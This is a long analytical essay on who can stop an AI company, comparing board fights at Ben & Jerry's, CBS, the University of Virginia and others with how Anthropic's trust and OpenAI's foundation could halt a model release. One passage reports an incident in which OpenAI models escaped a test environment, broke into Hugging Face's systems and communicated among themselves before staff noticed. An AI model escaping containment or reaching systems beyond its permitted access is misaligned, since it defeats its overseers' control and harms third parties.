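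The two sides settled in September, a few weeks before trial. CBS withdrew the share plan and six directors left. National Amusements promised not to propose a merger with Viacom for two years. CBS's chief executive, Les Moonves, left the day of the settlement after several women accused him of sexual misconduct, which he denied. The CBS and Viacom boards agreed to merge in August 2019, and the Redstones controlled the combined company.

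The independent directors had a plausible duty to the shareholders who owned most of CBS. But their seats were also at risk, and Moonves, who voted with them, stood to lose power in a merger. The case is better evidence that directors can believe a fight is their duty than that all of them were disinterested.

### What the three disputes have in common

| | Ben & Jerry's | University of Virginia | CBS |
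|---|---|---|---|
| What the directors said they were protecting | The social mission and the brand | The university's long-term position | Shareholders with few or no votes |
| Who was warned | Unilever, whose appointee had backed the policy a year earlier | The president, two days before the announcement; staff and donors had no warning | The controlling shareholder, three days before the vote |
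| Who could leave or withhold support | Unilever, its investors and the licensee | Faculty, deans, donors and the governor | The controlling shareholder, with about 80% of the votes |
| Who won | Unilever and then Magnum, though litigation continues | The president | Mostly the controlling shareholder |
| Whether the directors got what they wanted | No on sales; some promised payments | No | A delay, but not a lasting change in control |

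Surprise does not explain these results. Virginia's board gave almost no warning and lost because it had not prepared anyone outside the board. Ben & Jerry's directors made their policy known a year ahead, and Unilever still transferred the business without their consent. At CBS, three days' warning gave the other side time to change the bylaws. Warning people may reduce anger, but it does not help much against an opponent with enough formal power to respond.

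A better explanation is that each board had authority over one decision but depended on others for what happened next. The Ben & Jerry's board could refuse to renew a licence but could not stop the parent company from transferring the business. Virginia's board could dismiss a president but relied on the faculty to run the university. The CBS directors could approve new shares, but their opponent could rewrite the rules for approving them. Before acting, all three boards could have identified the people they depended on, even if they could not predict exactly what those people would do.

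### A board that won

Mission-driven boards sometimes win these disputes. In July 2019 the board of Planned Parenthood, the American reproductive health organisation, dismissed its president, Leana Wen, after about eight months. Wen wrote that the directors had ended her employment at a "secret meeting" while she was negotiating her departure in good faith. She attributed the split to "philosophical differences" over the organisation's direction. She wanted to present Planned Parenthood mainly as a health care provider, and said the board's new leaders wanted more emphasis on campaigning for abortion rights.

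The two sides fought hard over what their shared mission required, and the board used secrecy much as OpenAI's did, but this dismissal lasted. The directors immediately appointed Alexis McGill Johnson, who knew the organisation well from her years on its board, and she took the job permanently in 2020. No large group of employees threatened to follow Wen, and no outside partner offered to hire them. Wen had also had little time to build a following, whereas Altman had led OpenAI for years. We can't tell from one case which of these differences mattered most, but it shows that a board can dismiss a leader by secret vote without the decision being reversed.

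### What chosen cases can show

One good example would disprove the claim that sincere directors never start hard contests. Virginia comes close, and the court's finding of good faith at Market Basket is stronger evidence because a judge heard the witnesses. Ben & Jerry's and CBS are weaker evidence because people on both boards may have had private reasons to fight.

The cases can't show how often such fights happen, because nobody drew them at random from a list of boards. They also can't show that boards usually lose, because newspapers and scholars write more about dismissals that fail than about ones that succeed. Suppose boards win 70 of 100 fights, and the public hears about one in ten of the wins but six in ten of the defeats. The public would then know of 7 wins and 18 defeats, so boards would seem to lose 72% of their fights instead of 30%.

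The same problem affects Fried and Reiter's comparison. They found only three companies with what they call mission guardians, people whom investors do not choose but who can override them to protect a mission. Two of the three had a public crisis, which is a serious warning to founders. But Ben & Jerry's also had about twenty years without one, and its board's claimed success at Waterbury happened in private.

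## Who could do what in a dispute at Anthropic or OpenAI today?

The agreement between Unilever and the Ben & Jerry's directors was about twenty years old before an open dispute tested its limits. The rules at Anthropic and OpenAI are much newer. OpenAI restructured in October 2025, and Anthropic adopted a new charter when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. At both companies, a body that investors don't control chooses most or all of the directors. But stopping the chief executive would require quite different powers at each company.

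### Anthropic's seven seats

Anthropic's board has seven seats. Stockholders fill three of them by a general vote and the Long-Term Benefit Trust fills the other four, as Zinner explains in *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the voting power on general matters and is held by a company that the seven co-founders own. Holders of Class A shares divide the remaining 49.9%. The founders can therefore choose three directors even if every other stockholder objects, but their share has no vote on the trust's four.

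While all seven founders remain, any four of them can direct the share. If they can't form a majority, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining. Directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* describes as a traditional defence against hostile takeovers.

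The trust has five seats, one of which was empty when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. Trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. The four trustees are Neil Shah, who chairs the trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke; and physicist Christopher Stubbs. Trustees appoint new trustees by majority vote and serve one-year terms that they can renew indefinitely.

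The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust must notify the board's nominating and governance committee before they appoint a new trustee. The committee's members include Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The notice requirement gives the committee time to object but does not by itself let it block the appointment.

The trust has four board seats to fill, but Zinner notes that one of them requires additional approval. The trust can therefore be sure of filling only three on its own, one short of a majority. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which vote only on certain limited matters. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic planned to use these shares as tie-breaker votes on some corporate issues. A rule that let a board committee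 refuse the trust's candidate and then sent the disagreement to the employees would fit both Zinner's and Business Standard's descriptions, but this is an inference from two brief accounts.

An empty seat on Anthropic's board can also help whichever side wants to leave things as they are. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026), lists the trust's directors in early October 2026 as Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former White House official Chris Liddell and Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan. The trust's fourth seat had been vacant since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The other directors were the two Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi, whom preferred stockholders had elected. That left three directors on each side, and the charter of the time let the chief executive break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. Anthropic has since replaced that charter, so the tie-break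 may no longer exist, in which case a tied motion would fail.

### Can anyone overrule the trust?

Stockholders used to be able to change the trust's arrangements if enough of them agreed. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post about earlier versions of the charter, reported the supermajorities required. Its author had suspected that the trust might be powerless, and still had those concerns after reading the charter.

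The charter in force in October 2026, which loops examined, gave stockholders no way to overrule the trust. They could convert the trust's special share into ordinary stock, but only with the trust's consent. Any power to dissolve the trust without its consent therefore had to come from the trust agreement, which was not public. A separate voting agreement, which loops thought might bind the trust to choose directors in a certain way, was not public either. Anthropic may have released some of this material with the offering, as loops expected it might.

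Some way to override Anthropic's trust appears to have survived the offering. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's October filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The cover of the November amendment is consistent with this. It states that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove its directors, which leaves room for exceptions.

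If Mowshowitz is right, the old supermajorities are a poor guide to the current rules. Amazon and Google are two of Anthropic's largest outside investors, with 14.6% and 13.4% of its shares, but those shares carry no general vote. The people who could overrule the trust mostly work at Anthropic, so the trust's protection depends on how many employees have to agree. OpenAI's staff backed their chief executive so heavily in 2023 that even a very high threshold might not have saved the directors who removed him.

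### OpenAI's two boards

OpenAI's commercial business is also a public benefit corporation, but the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints all of the company's directors. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, only that board can appoint them, and it can also remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself, or, in most cases, create new shares that vote on directors. Investors therefore can't dilute the Foundation's control the way the CBS directors tried to dilute the Redstones' control.

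The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to make an AI model safer and can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. The memorandum also calls for a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

On those subjects, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission, while Anthropic's must balance the mission against stockholders' financial interests. Unlike an OpenAI director, an Anthropic director could therefore lawfully treat lost revenue as one reason to release a risky model.

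Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, does not, but he can attend its meetings and must receive everything its directors receive. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a commitment to have at least two Foundation-only directors within a year. Not For Private Gain (2026), an audit by lawyers who opposed the restructuring, found in September that OpenAI had not yet named the second. The Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, that month. He is a non-voting observer on the company's board, according to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026).

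### A disputed release at Anthropic

Suppose Anthropic's chief executive wants to release a model in two weeks, and some of the trust's directors consider it too dangerous. They must first bring the decision to the board. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for management to defer to the board on releases. If there is none, the release goes ahead unless a majority of directors intervenes.

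A challenge to a model release at Anthropic could start with the board's safety and risk committee. In October its members were Narasimhan and Liddell, both chosen by the trust. They could question staff within days, but would probably need the full board to order a halt. If the three directors elected by the general vote support the release, the directors in the trust's four seats would decide the outcome.

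| Situation | Votes for a halt | Votes against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four of the trust's directors want a halt | 4 | 3 | Halt |
| One of the four disagrees | 3 | 4 | Release |
| One seat is empty and the other three want a halt | 3 | 3 | Release, because the motion fails |
| The trust removes two directors who oppose a halt, but replaces neither | 2 | 3 | Release |
| The trust replaces both with people who want a halt | 4 | 3 | Halt |

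Four united directors could act within days. If the chief executive ignored them, they could dismiss him by the same 4–3 vote. The founders could not use their 50.1% to block either decision, because they could not remove the trust's directors. But the four would have no votes to spare. If one of their four seats were empty, the other three would need an opponent to attend the meeting to reach the usual quorum of four.

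Now suppose only two of the four want a halt, and the trustees agree with them. An introduction to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) states that the trust can stop company decisions. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the October filing denies the trust authority over daily management and strategy. Both accounts can be true if the trust can stop a decision only by changing the directors.

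As the table shows, the trustees would need two replacements ready before removing the two opponents would be enough, and one of the replacements might need somebody else's approval. Kreps's seat was still vacant more than four months after he left, so trustees who began looking for candidates during the dispute would probably be too late. The trustees could still warn the two opponents that they planned to replace them, which might change a vote without anyone leaving.

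The trustees might also hear about the release too late. The trust's original design included advance notice of certain important board actions, according to Morley and colleagues. The charter in force before the offering had a similar rule, which loops says covered actions such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. An ordinary release to customers doesn't obviously fall under either example, so the trustees may depend on a director or an employee to tell them.

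If the directors voted for a halt, the founders could ask the employees to help overrule the trust. Organising a vote to overrule it would probably take weeks, and the halt would stand in the meantime. It would be much quicker for the chief executive to persuade one of the four directors.

A majority that included one of the trust's directors might also try to change the board before the trust could replace anyone. The trust is a stockholder, so a judge would probably apply the test from *Coster* to any interference with its election of directors. The judge could issue a temporary order within days, but a final ruling might take months or years.

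### A disputed release at OpenAI

At OpenAI, the dispute would start with an internal Safety Advisory Group, which assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. The chief executive or a delegate then decides whether the model is safe enough to release, under a policy called the Preparedness Framework. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI had not updated this policy since before the restructuring, so the framework did not mention the committee's power to stop a release. Employees who relied on the policy alone could easily treat the chief executive's approval as final.

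The committee can begin by requesting more information, which requires no vote and lets everyone treat any delay as part of an ordinary review. Kolter testified during Elon Musk's lawsuit that the committee's requests had often delayed models.

If questions don't settle the matter, the committee can order a halt as soon as its members can meet. The memorandum gives the chief executive no veto. If the approval right covers every release, OpenAI's management would need the committee's agreement to proceed, so the committee could stop a release by withholding approval. Anthropic's directors would need four votes to stop one.

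The scope of that right is uncertain because OpenAI has not published the contract or explained what it counts as "safety and security". A model that could help somebody make a biological weapon clearly raises a safety issue. A model that makes users emotionally dependent might raise one too, but management could argue that this is a product design question outside the committee's authority. Unilever and the Ben & Jerry's directors had the same kind of argument about the "social mission".

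The chief executive could also appeal to the Foundation's full board. Boards can usually change the powers or members of their committees. The Foundation has to notify California's attorney general before it materially changes this committee's authority, but the memorandum doesn't require the attorney general's consent or set a waiting period. The memorandum also doesn't mention replacing the committee's ordinary members. If most of the Foundation's directors wanted the model released, they could probably end the halt within days.

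They could also take the committee's side. The Foundation could then replace company directors who resisted, and the new directors could dismiss the chief executive. The memorandum requires 21 days' notice to the attorney general before the Foundation agrees to a change of control, a change of mission, a loss of its special voting rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. It requires no notice before a dismissal, so another surprise vote like the one in 2023 would not breach it. In Fortune (2026), Jesse Fried argues that the present directors are "not really constrained" any more than their predecessors were.

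California's attorney general could sue in the San Francisco Superior Court if OpenAI broke the memorandum, but even an urgent case could outlast a two-week dispute over a release. A phone call from the attorney general might work faster, much as the governor's warning did at the University of Virginia.

### Powers that no document settles

Staff at both companies could change the result by threatening to leave, regardless of their voting power, but they may not all support the same side. Employees who own shares may resent a halt that lowers the value of those shares, while safety researchers may leave if the company releases a model they consider dangerous. Directors can't easily find out which group is larger without revealing the dispute.

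Suppliers of computing power have influence without votes. Seven companies bought Anthropic shares privately alongside the public offering, and five of them already sell it chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Their new shares carry no general vote, but their contracts affect when Anthropic can draw on financing. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. A long halt might reduce that funding without anyone at Google making a threat.

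Anthropic is probably in no immediate danger from this. It had about $70.7 billion in commitments falling due in the year after September 30, but expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and the private sale. Zinner also cautions that the suppliers' contractual rights don't show that the suppliers have used those rights to pressure the company. Directors deciding whether to delay a product could still worry about the next round of financing.

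OpenAI's Foundation owns 26% of the company, a stake that Not For Private Gain values at close to $200 billion. If a halt lowers the company's value, the Foundation has less money for its charitable work. Its directors may sincerely see that as harm to the mission, even though the company's directors must disregard stockholders' returns when they make safety decisions. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many directors on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

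OpenAI's reported plan to sell shares to the public, in 2027 or sooner, could increase these pressures. It could also change the rules, and Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that the Foundation's voting rights and the committee's contract will remain in force after the sale.

Management's control of information may matter more than any of these. Kolter is entitled to everything the company's directors receive, but that doesn't help if management has told them nothing. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. The company took about a week to realise its own models were responsible. One of its teams had noticed as early as May that AI agents were communicating with each other, but had not understood what this meant.

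*Not For Private Gain* could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs. It also found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Part-time directors without their own staff would have to learn about a problem from the people they might need to overrule, and in this case those people were slow to recognise it.

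### How directors have used these powers since 2023

Stokel-Walker asked in November 2026 who could stop an AI company, and began with Sam Altman's dismissal three years earlier. The best evidence of what has happened since is Kolter's testimony that the committee twice formally requested a delay to a model and met no pushback. The committee used its formal power, but the company complied, so there was no hard contest over it.

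The testimony modestly supports the idea that well-intentioned people can settle such matters quietly. But OpenAI has not said which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. A short delay to a minor product would be weak evidence of what would happen if the committee wanted to stop the company's most important release of the year. Kreps's departure from Anthropic's board is even weaker evidence, since Loops presumes that he had a conflict of interest.

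### Which fights the rules provide for

The people who designed Anthropic's structure evidently expected disagreements over who should control the company. They provided for founders who can't agree, founders who leave, and apparently a trust that both the founders and employees oppose. The public rules are much less clear about a disagreement over a particular model, and the trust has its majority only if all its seats are filled. On that point, the design depends on trustees, directors and founders reaching agreement.

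OpenAI has clearer rules for stopping a release. Its weakness is that the Foundation is supposed to supervise a company that has mostly the same directors as the Foundation itself. To address this, the memorandum requires directors who sit on both boards to take annual training on their duties to each. Training may help a director who is confused about those duties, but it won't settle a dispute between two directors who understand them and disagree about whether a model is safe.

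Both designs also give some advantage to whoever moves first. At Anthropic, the trustees would do better to replace a director before the founders organised the employees, and the founders would do better to start organising before the trustees found a candidate. At OpenAI, a majority of the Foundation's directors could change the committee's membership before it voted on a release. A notice period for such changes would reduce the advantage.

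Publishing the rest of the rules would also help. OpenAI could release the committee's contract, and Anthropic could release any parts of the trust and voting agreements it still keeps private. If Fearon's argument applies here, people are more likely to settle when they agree on who would win a fight. Neither company's staff, investors or regulators can currently tell from public documents who would win.

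## Will directors who guard an AI company's mission do too little or too much?

Legal scholars disagree about how directors who guard a company's mission are likely to fail. The more common view is that they will do too little, because financial pressure and the people who control the money will wear them down. Fried and Reiter accept that this could happen but argue that these directors may also do too much. Both sides use Sam Altman's removal from OpenAI as a main example. Those who fear directors will do too much point to the board's decision to fire him on a Friday, and those who expect too little point to its agreement to bring him back the following Tuesday.

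Guardians do "too much," in the sense used here, when they harm investors and also bring about the opposite of their mission, as they themselves understand it. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble." If guardians cost investors money but advance the mission, Fried and Reiter would say the arrangement may be working as intended.

| | The mission advances | The mission suffers |
|---|---|---|
| Investors do not lose | Profit and mission agree | Too little: the guardians gave way |
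| Investors lose | The arrangement works as intended | Too much: double trouble |

The table classifies results, not decisions. A careful decision can turn out badly, so double trouble doesn't prove that the guardians were careless.

### How money could wear guardians down

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, builds on a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. They imagine a listed company that gives up some profit to avoid doing harm. A bidder offers shareholders a higher price because it would drop that restraint. Each shareholder has too few votes to feel responsible for the outcome, so even those who would prefer the company to avoid harm sell. Directors who expect this drop the restraint themselves to keep control. Hart and Zingales call the process amoral drift, and their remedies take power from ordinary shareholders.

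OpenAI and Anthropic both adopted remedies of this kind, but the chapter argues that they were guarding against the wrong people. A young AI company needs scarce researchers and enormous computing power, and it can't pay for all of this in cash, so it pays partly in shares. The employees and suppliers who receive these shares become "superstakeholders", who profit as shareholders do but can also cripple the company by leaving. They want more profit than the mission allows and have more leverage than any ordinary shareholder, and the guardians have no comparable leverage over them.

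The claim about leverage is well supported. Altman once told an interviewer that Microsoft could effectively paralyse OpenAI's work by cutting off access to its servers, and in 2023 the employees' letter threatening to leave forced most of the board out. The claim about motives is less certain. A share sale that closed in February 2024 valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier, so employees had a lot to lose from a collapse. But at least one employee signed the letter out of concern for safety, and Ilya Sutskever's shares did not stop him from voting against Altman. The chapter also presents its account of those days as speculation.

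Employees can also use their leverage for the mission. One Anthropic employee has written publicly that they would quit if the company abolished its trust without a good replacement, and that they would not count their pay as a reason to stay. One person's promise is weak evidence of what thousands of colleagues would do, but it shows that owning shares does not determine which side an employee will take.

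The best evidence of directors doing too little to guard the mission comes from a year after the crisis. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have left its nonprofit as a large shareholder without control. According to Fried and Reiter, one apparent reason was that SoftBank had made new funding conditional on a for-profit company with no cap on investors' returns. OpenAI changed the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, whose approval it needed. The directors had apparently been ready to give up their control, and public officials stopped them. But most of these directors had joined after Altman's return, so the episode may reflect who replaced the old board more than individuals losing their resolve.

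Competition can also wear directors down. Fried and Reiter cite a February 2026 Wall Street Journal report about Anthropic's practice of pausing development of a model it could classify as dangerous. The company said it would end a pause if a competitor released a comparable or better model. An honest director could support this change, because a pause that only hands the lead to a less careful company may protect nobody. A director tired of resisting would support it too, and outsiders would have trouble telling the two directors apart.

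Anthropic's public listing probably changes the pressure on its directors more than it reduces it. A hostile bidder would still have to overcome the founders' votes and the trust's board seats, so the takeover threat in Hart and Zingales's theory is remote. Employees who can sell their shares on the market also depend less on any single private sale. But a share price lets employees and investors see within a day what halting a release cost.

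Roberto Tallarita, the law professor who first applied the idea of amoral drift to AI companies, concludes that even the most creative corporate arrangements cannot be "a long-term substitute for the public governance of catastrophic risks" (quoted in Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance*, 2023). Levine-Schnur and Ofir argue in *GenAI Models and the Hybrid Governance Trap* (2025) that companies mixing profit with a public mission lack enforceable accountability, though their main concern is whether such companies produce reliable knowledge. They call the influence of public-interest directors "largely symbolic", in a passage that Fried and Reiter quote, because these directors usually have no shareholder backing or financial leverage.

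OpenAI's directors have had more than "largely symbolic" influence. They were able to dismiss Altman, and Zico Kolter has testified that his committee twice delayed a model without any resistance. Both examples are consistent with a weaker claim, that directors who guard a mission have real power until they use it on something that employees, investors and suppliers care about enough to fight over.

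### Does Anthropic's trust have usable power?

The same doubt led to a long argument online about Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Critics first asked whether stockholders could abolish it. Later, some accepted that the trust had legal control over its board seats but doubted that the trustees would use it. The trustees had been slow to fill seats. The two with the most expertise in AI safety, Jason Matheny and Paul Christiano, had left, and neither the remaining trustees nor the directors they chose supervised the company full time. If trustees rely on Anthropic's leaders for advice about whom to appoint, those leaders could greatly influence the board without any formal power to choose it.

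An Anthropic employee with about a decade on nonprofit boards and similar bodies replied that critics misunderstood how boards normally work. The employee argued that influencing an appointment is very different from controlling it, that a few months is a reasonable time to spend finding the right director, and that the trustees are there as a backstop, not to manage the company day to day. The employee added that the trustees received reports on a new model's capabilities and safeguards before Anthropic went ahead with a release. If they still do, they are more likely to hear about a dangerous model in time than the charter alone would suggest. Another participant pointed out that an empty seat can mislead outsiders, because a board may have emergency candidates ready while it waits for a better one to resolve a conflict of interest.

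One critic, who admitted to having no particular expertise in corporate governance, answered that a board that behaved normally would be far too weak to supervise a technology that its own developers consider extremely dangerous. Research on ordinary boards gives this some support, since management usually controls what directors see and directors often keep their doubts to themselves. The employee may be right that Anthropic's trust is behaving normally, but that is little comfort if normal boards find out about serious problems late.

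The critic also listed changes that would be reassuring:

- A safety researcher could report directly to the trustees, preferably as the trust's own employee, so that Anthropic could not dismiss them.
- The trust could hire independent staff, and at least one trustee could work full time.
- Dario Amodei could tell employees that he would not manoeuvre aggressively against directors who tried to remove him, and that employees should not help anyone undermine the board.

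The first two would give trustees information that management had not filtered. The third is a promise that addresses the superstakeholders. Nobody could enforce it in court, but Amodei would find it embarrassing to break, and employees who had heard it might be slower to sign a letter like the one at OpenAI.

John Morley and his co-authors, who designed the trust, also considered the danger that trustees would do too much. In a passage that Fried and Reiter quote, they describe the stockholders' power to change the trust without the trustees' consent as "a kind of failsafe". They designed the required majority to grow over time because they thought commitment would matter more as the technology became more powerful. To hold trustees accountable, they also let the company, and stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough, sue to enforce the trust's terms.

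These safeguards mostly discourage trustees from doing too much. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that stockholders might sue trustees who harmed the company, but presumably would not sue trustees who allowed an unsafe but profitable strategy. Under the failsafe, trustees who do too much risk losing their positions, while those who do too little risk only criticism. Trustees own no shares in Anthropic, which removes one reason to give in but gives them no reason to work hard.

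When Fried and Reiter called the failsafe a kill switch in May 2026, a large enough majority of stockholders could use it. If the founders and employees now hold that power together, as Mowshowitz concludes, it has passed to the people who, according to the theory of amoral drift, are most dangerous to the mission. Outside investors would have less protection from the trustees, and the trustees would have more reason to avoid upsetting staff. Much would depend on whether Anthropic employees think more like shareholders or like the one who promised to quit.

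### Guardians who answer to nobody

According to Fried and Reiter, founders who install guardians believe that a company should serve society as well as its investors, that directors chosen by investors will not do this, and that guardians answerable only to themselves can represent society. Fried and Reiter mainly attack the third belief. Because benefit to humanity can't be measured the way profit can, nobody can design pay that reliably rewards guardians for achieving it. If investors also can't replace the guardians, no one can correct them when they misjudge what the mission requires.

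Fried and Reiter do not find it reassuring that foundations and trusts control several successful companies. The trust that controls Hershey, the chocolate maker, exists to support a school, so it benefits when the company makes money. The foundation that controls the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk relies on the company's profits to pay for research and other causes. Patagonia and Bosch have missions but no outside investors. That leaves Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic, which combine outside investors with a mission that can sharply conflict with profit.

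OpenAI is a weaker example of double trouble than Fried and Reiter suggest. They write that safety concerns apparently helped motivate Altman's dismissal, and that it backfired because he stayed while safety-minded colleagues such as Sutskever and Mira Murati eventually left. But WilmerHale found that safety concerns did not drive the decision, and Murati is an odd example because she had wanted Altman to stay. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that the directors may have had other motives, but think double trouble followed regardless.

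The directors defeated their own purpose even if they did not dismiss Altman over safety, because that purpose depends on what they thought their mission required. If they acted because they couldn't trust what Altman told them, they wanted a board that could supervise its chief executive. They failed at that too, since most of them lost their seats and Altman rejoined the board in March 2024. The safety committee has since gained stronger guarantees of its powers, but the attorneys general obtained those during the 2025 restructuring.

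The other half of double trouble, harm to investors, fits OpenAI less well. Investors could have lost nearly everything if the staff had left, but OpenAI's valuation reached $80 billion within three months. Fried and Reiter write that guardians "endangered or harmed" investors, and at OpenAI only "endangered" clearly applies. A near miss still gives investors good reason to worry, but it is not the same as the losses at Unilever.

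Critics can also object that two crises are very little evidence. Ben & Jerry's had guardians for about 25 years, OpenAI's commercial arm has had them for nearly eight, and Anthropic has had its trust for about three and a half. Two crises in roughly 37 company-years is about one every 18 years, but a standard statistical range for the true rate runs from about one in 150 years to one in five. Even this range assumes that the three companies face similar risks and that one year's risk does not depend on the last. Guardians could be very dangerous, or the two companies that had crises could have been unlucky. Fried and Reiter say that such arrangements might work indefinitely elsewhere.

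There is also no proper comparison group. The two scholars doubt that either crisis would have happened if the directors had answered to people with money at stake. But the directors of CBS and Allegro answered to stockholders, some of whom could remove them, and still used formal power in a struggle over control. Accountability might make reckless fights rarer without eliminating them, but measuring that effect would require studying many more boards.

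Fried and Reiter largely agree with the people they criticise that, in the short run, directors are likely to do too little. They doubt that OpenAI's present directors will act as the board did in 2023, because whoever chose them presumably expected them to behave differently. Holding OpenAI back would benefit the public less now that it has strong rivals, and engineers could take an abandoned project elsewhere. The Foundation would also have less money to give away if the company earned less.

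Their concern that directors will do too much is mainly about the long run, because guardians choose successors whom nobody can predict. In 2000 hardly anyone could have imagined that Ben & Jerry's directors would one day fight Unilever over sales in the West Bank. The two views therefore conflict less than they appear to, since a board may be too timid for many years and then become reckless under different directors.

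### How the same board can do both

A board can also go from one failure to the other without changing its members. In a hypothetical example, problems with the chief executive do one unit of harm to the mission each year. The directors can stop this only by dismissing the chief executive, which would do the organisation ten units of harm. Directors who wait until the accumulated harm exceeds the harm from dismissal will do nothing for ten years and act in the eleventh. An observer would say they were doing too little in the fifth year and might say they were doing too much in the eleventh, though they followed the same rule throughout.

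If those directors could also fix each problem by ordering an independent inquiry or a short delay, at a cost of half a unit, they would do so every year. After ten years the total cost would be five units, and they would have dismissed nobody. The example leaves out a lot, including that directors might order pointless inquiries, but it shows why a board whose only strong power is dismissal may seem passive and then extreme.

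OpenAI's old board partly fits this pattern. Some directors' doubts about Altman went back at least a year, yet outsiders saw almost no sign of conflict until the board announced his dismissal. The fit is imperfect because Sutskever was also waiting for a majority, and because the directors could have tried something milder than firing Altman.

A board that has long been inactive will also find it harder to carry out a sudden move. Employees who have never seen it refuse anything will not expect it to dismiss a popular leader, and the directors will not have learned from smaller disputes how employees or suppliers react. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests that OpenAI's board may have misread the mood among staff and at Microsoft because it had no ordinary shareholders to answer to and was remote from daily work. If so, the insulation meant to protect the directors from pressure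 also kept them from hearing a warning. This explanation fits the three outside directors better than Sutskever, who worked at the company.

### Choosing directors and writing rules

Both camps reject the assumption that good people make rules for disputes unnecessary. Those who expect directors to do too little think sincere directors will face more pressure than they can resist. Fried and Reiter think sincere directors may resist the pressure and make a serious mistake that nobody is in a position to correct.

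These concerns lead to different priorities when choosing directors. A founder worried that directors will do too little would look for people with plenty of time and technical knowledge, no shares in the company and few friends among its executives. A founder worried that they will do too much would want people who have run large organisations, know how staff and suppliers are likely to respond, and can admit a mistake. One person could meet all of these requirements, but the first founder would value a willingness to start a fight and the second would distrust it. Holden Karnofsky prefers directors who will create conflict if, and only if, it is needed. Such directors would satisfy both founders, but they are hard to identify in an interview.

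*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* considers ways to weaken superstakeholders instead of strengthening guardians. A company could give employees more shares if it met safety goals over three years and fewer if it didn't. An outside body, such as Anthropic's trust, would measure the results. But safety metrics may be easy to manipulate, and some harms could take much longer than three years to appear. If employees had to wait longer for their shares, many would work elsewhere.

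Alternatively, the company could borrow on unusual terms and use the money to pay employees and suppliers in cash. Legal scholars have proposed bonds that a company need not repay if it meets its social goals, and cheap loans that turn into shares if it abandons its mission. They concede in the chapter that few lenders would accept such terms. Such borrowing would cover very little of spending commitments as large as Anthropic's.

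Fried and Reiter prefer a kill switch, although they recognise that it makes guardians more likely to do too little. They expect that investors would not use it when humanity was really at risk, partly because of how the public and the government would react. This expectation is the weakest part of their case, because people in a serious dispute will disagree about whether humanity is at risk, and those with large shareholdings may find it easier to believe that it isn't.

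| Rule | If guardians tend to do too little | If guardians tend to do too much |
|---|---|---|
| Stockholders or employees can overrule the guardians | Makes the problem worse | Helps |
| Guardians have their own full-time staff | Helps | Helps, because they act on better information |
| Guardians can delay a product without dismissing anyone | Helps | Helps if they use it instead of dismissal |
| The company pays employees in cash, not shares | Helps | May hurt, because employees have less reason to resist a reckless board |

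Founders could adopt the second and third rules without deciding which camp is right. The first and last require that decision, because people who can wear down a good board can often also stop a bad one.

Fried and Reiter predict that few companies will deliberately install guardians whom investors cannot remove. They are probably right, but that rarity would not show that guardians fail. Investors lose money when guardians give up profit, while most of the benefit goes to other people, so investors would have reason to avoid the structure even if it worked perfectly. Fried and Reiter add that guardians at only one or two companies may do society little good, since competitors without guardians will take the profitable work those companies turn down.

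Tallarita therefore wants governments to take over the task, and Fried and Reiter warn regulators not to count on companies to volunteer. So far, public officials have kept guardians in place at one AI company, OpenAI. They had the power to do so because OpenAI began as a charity.
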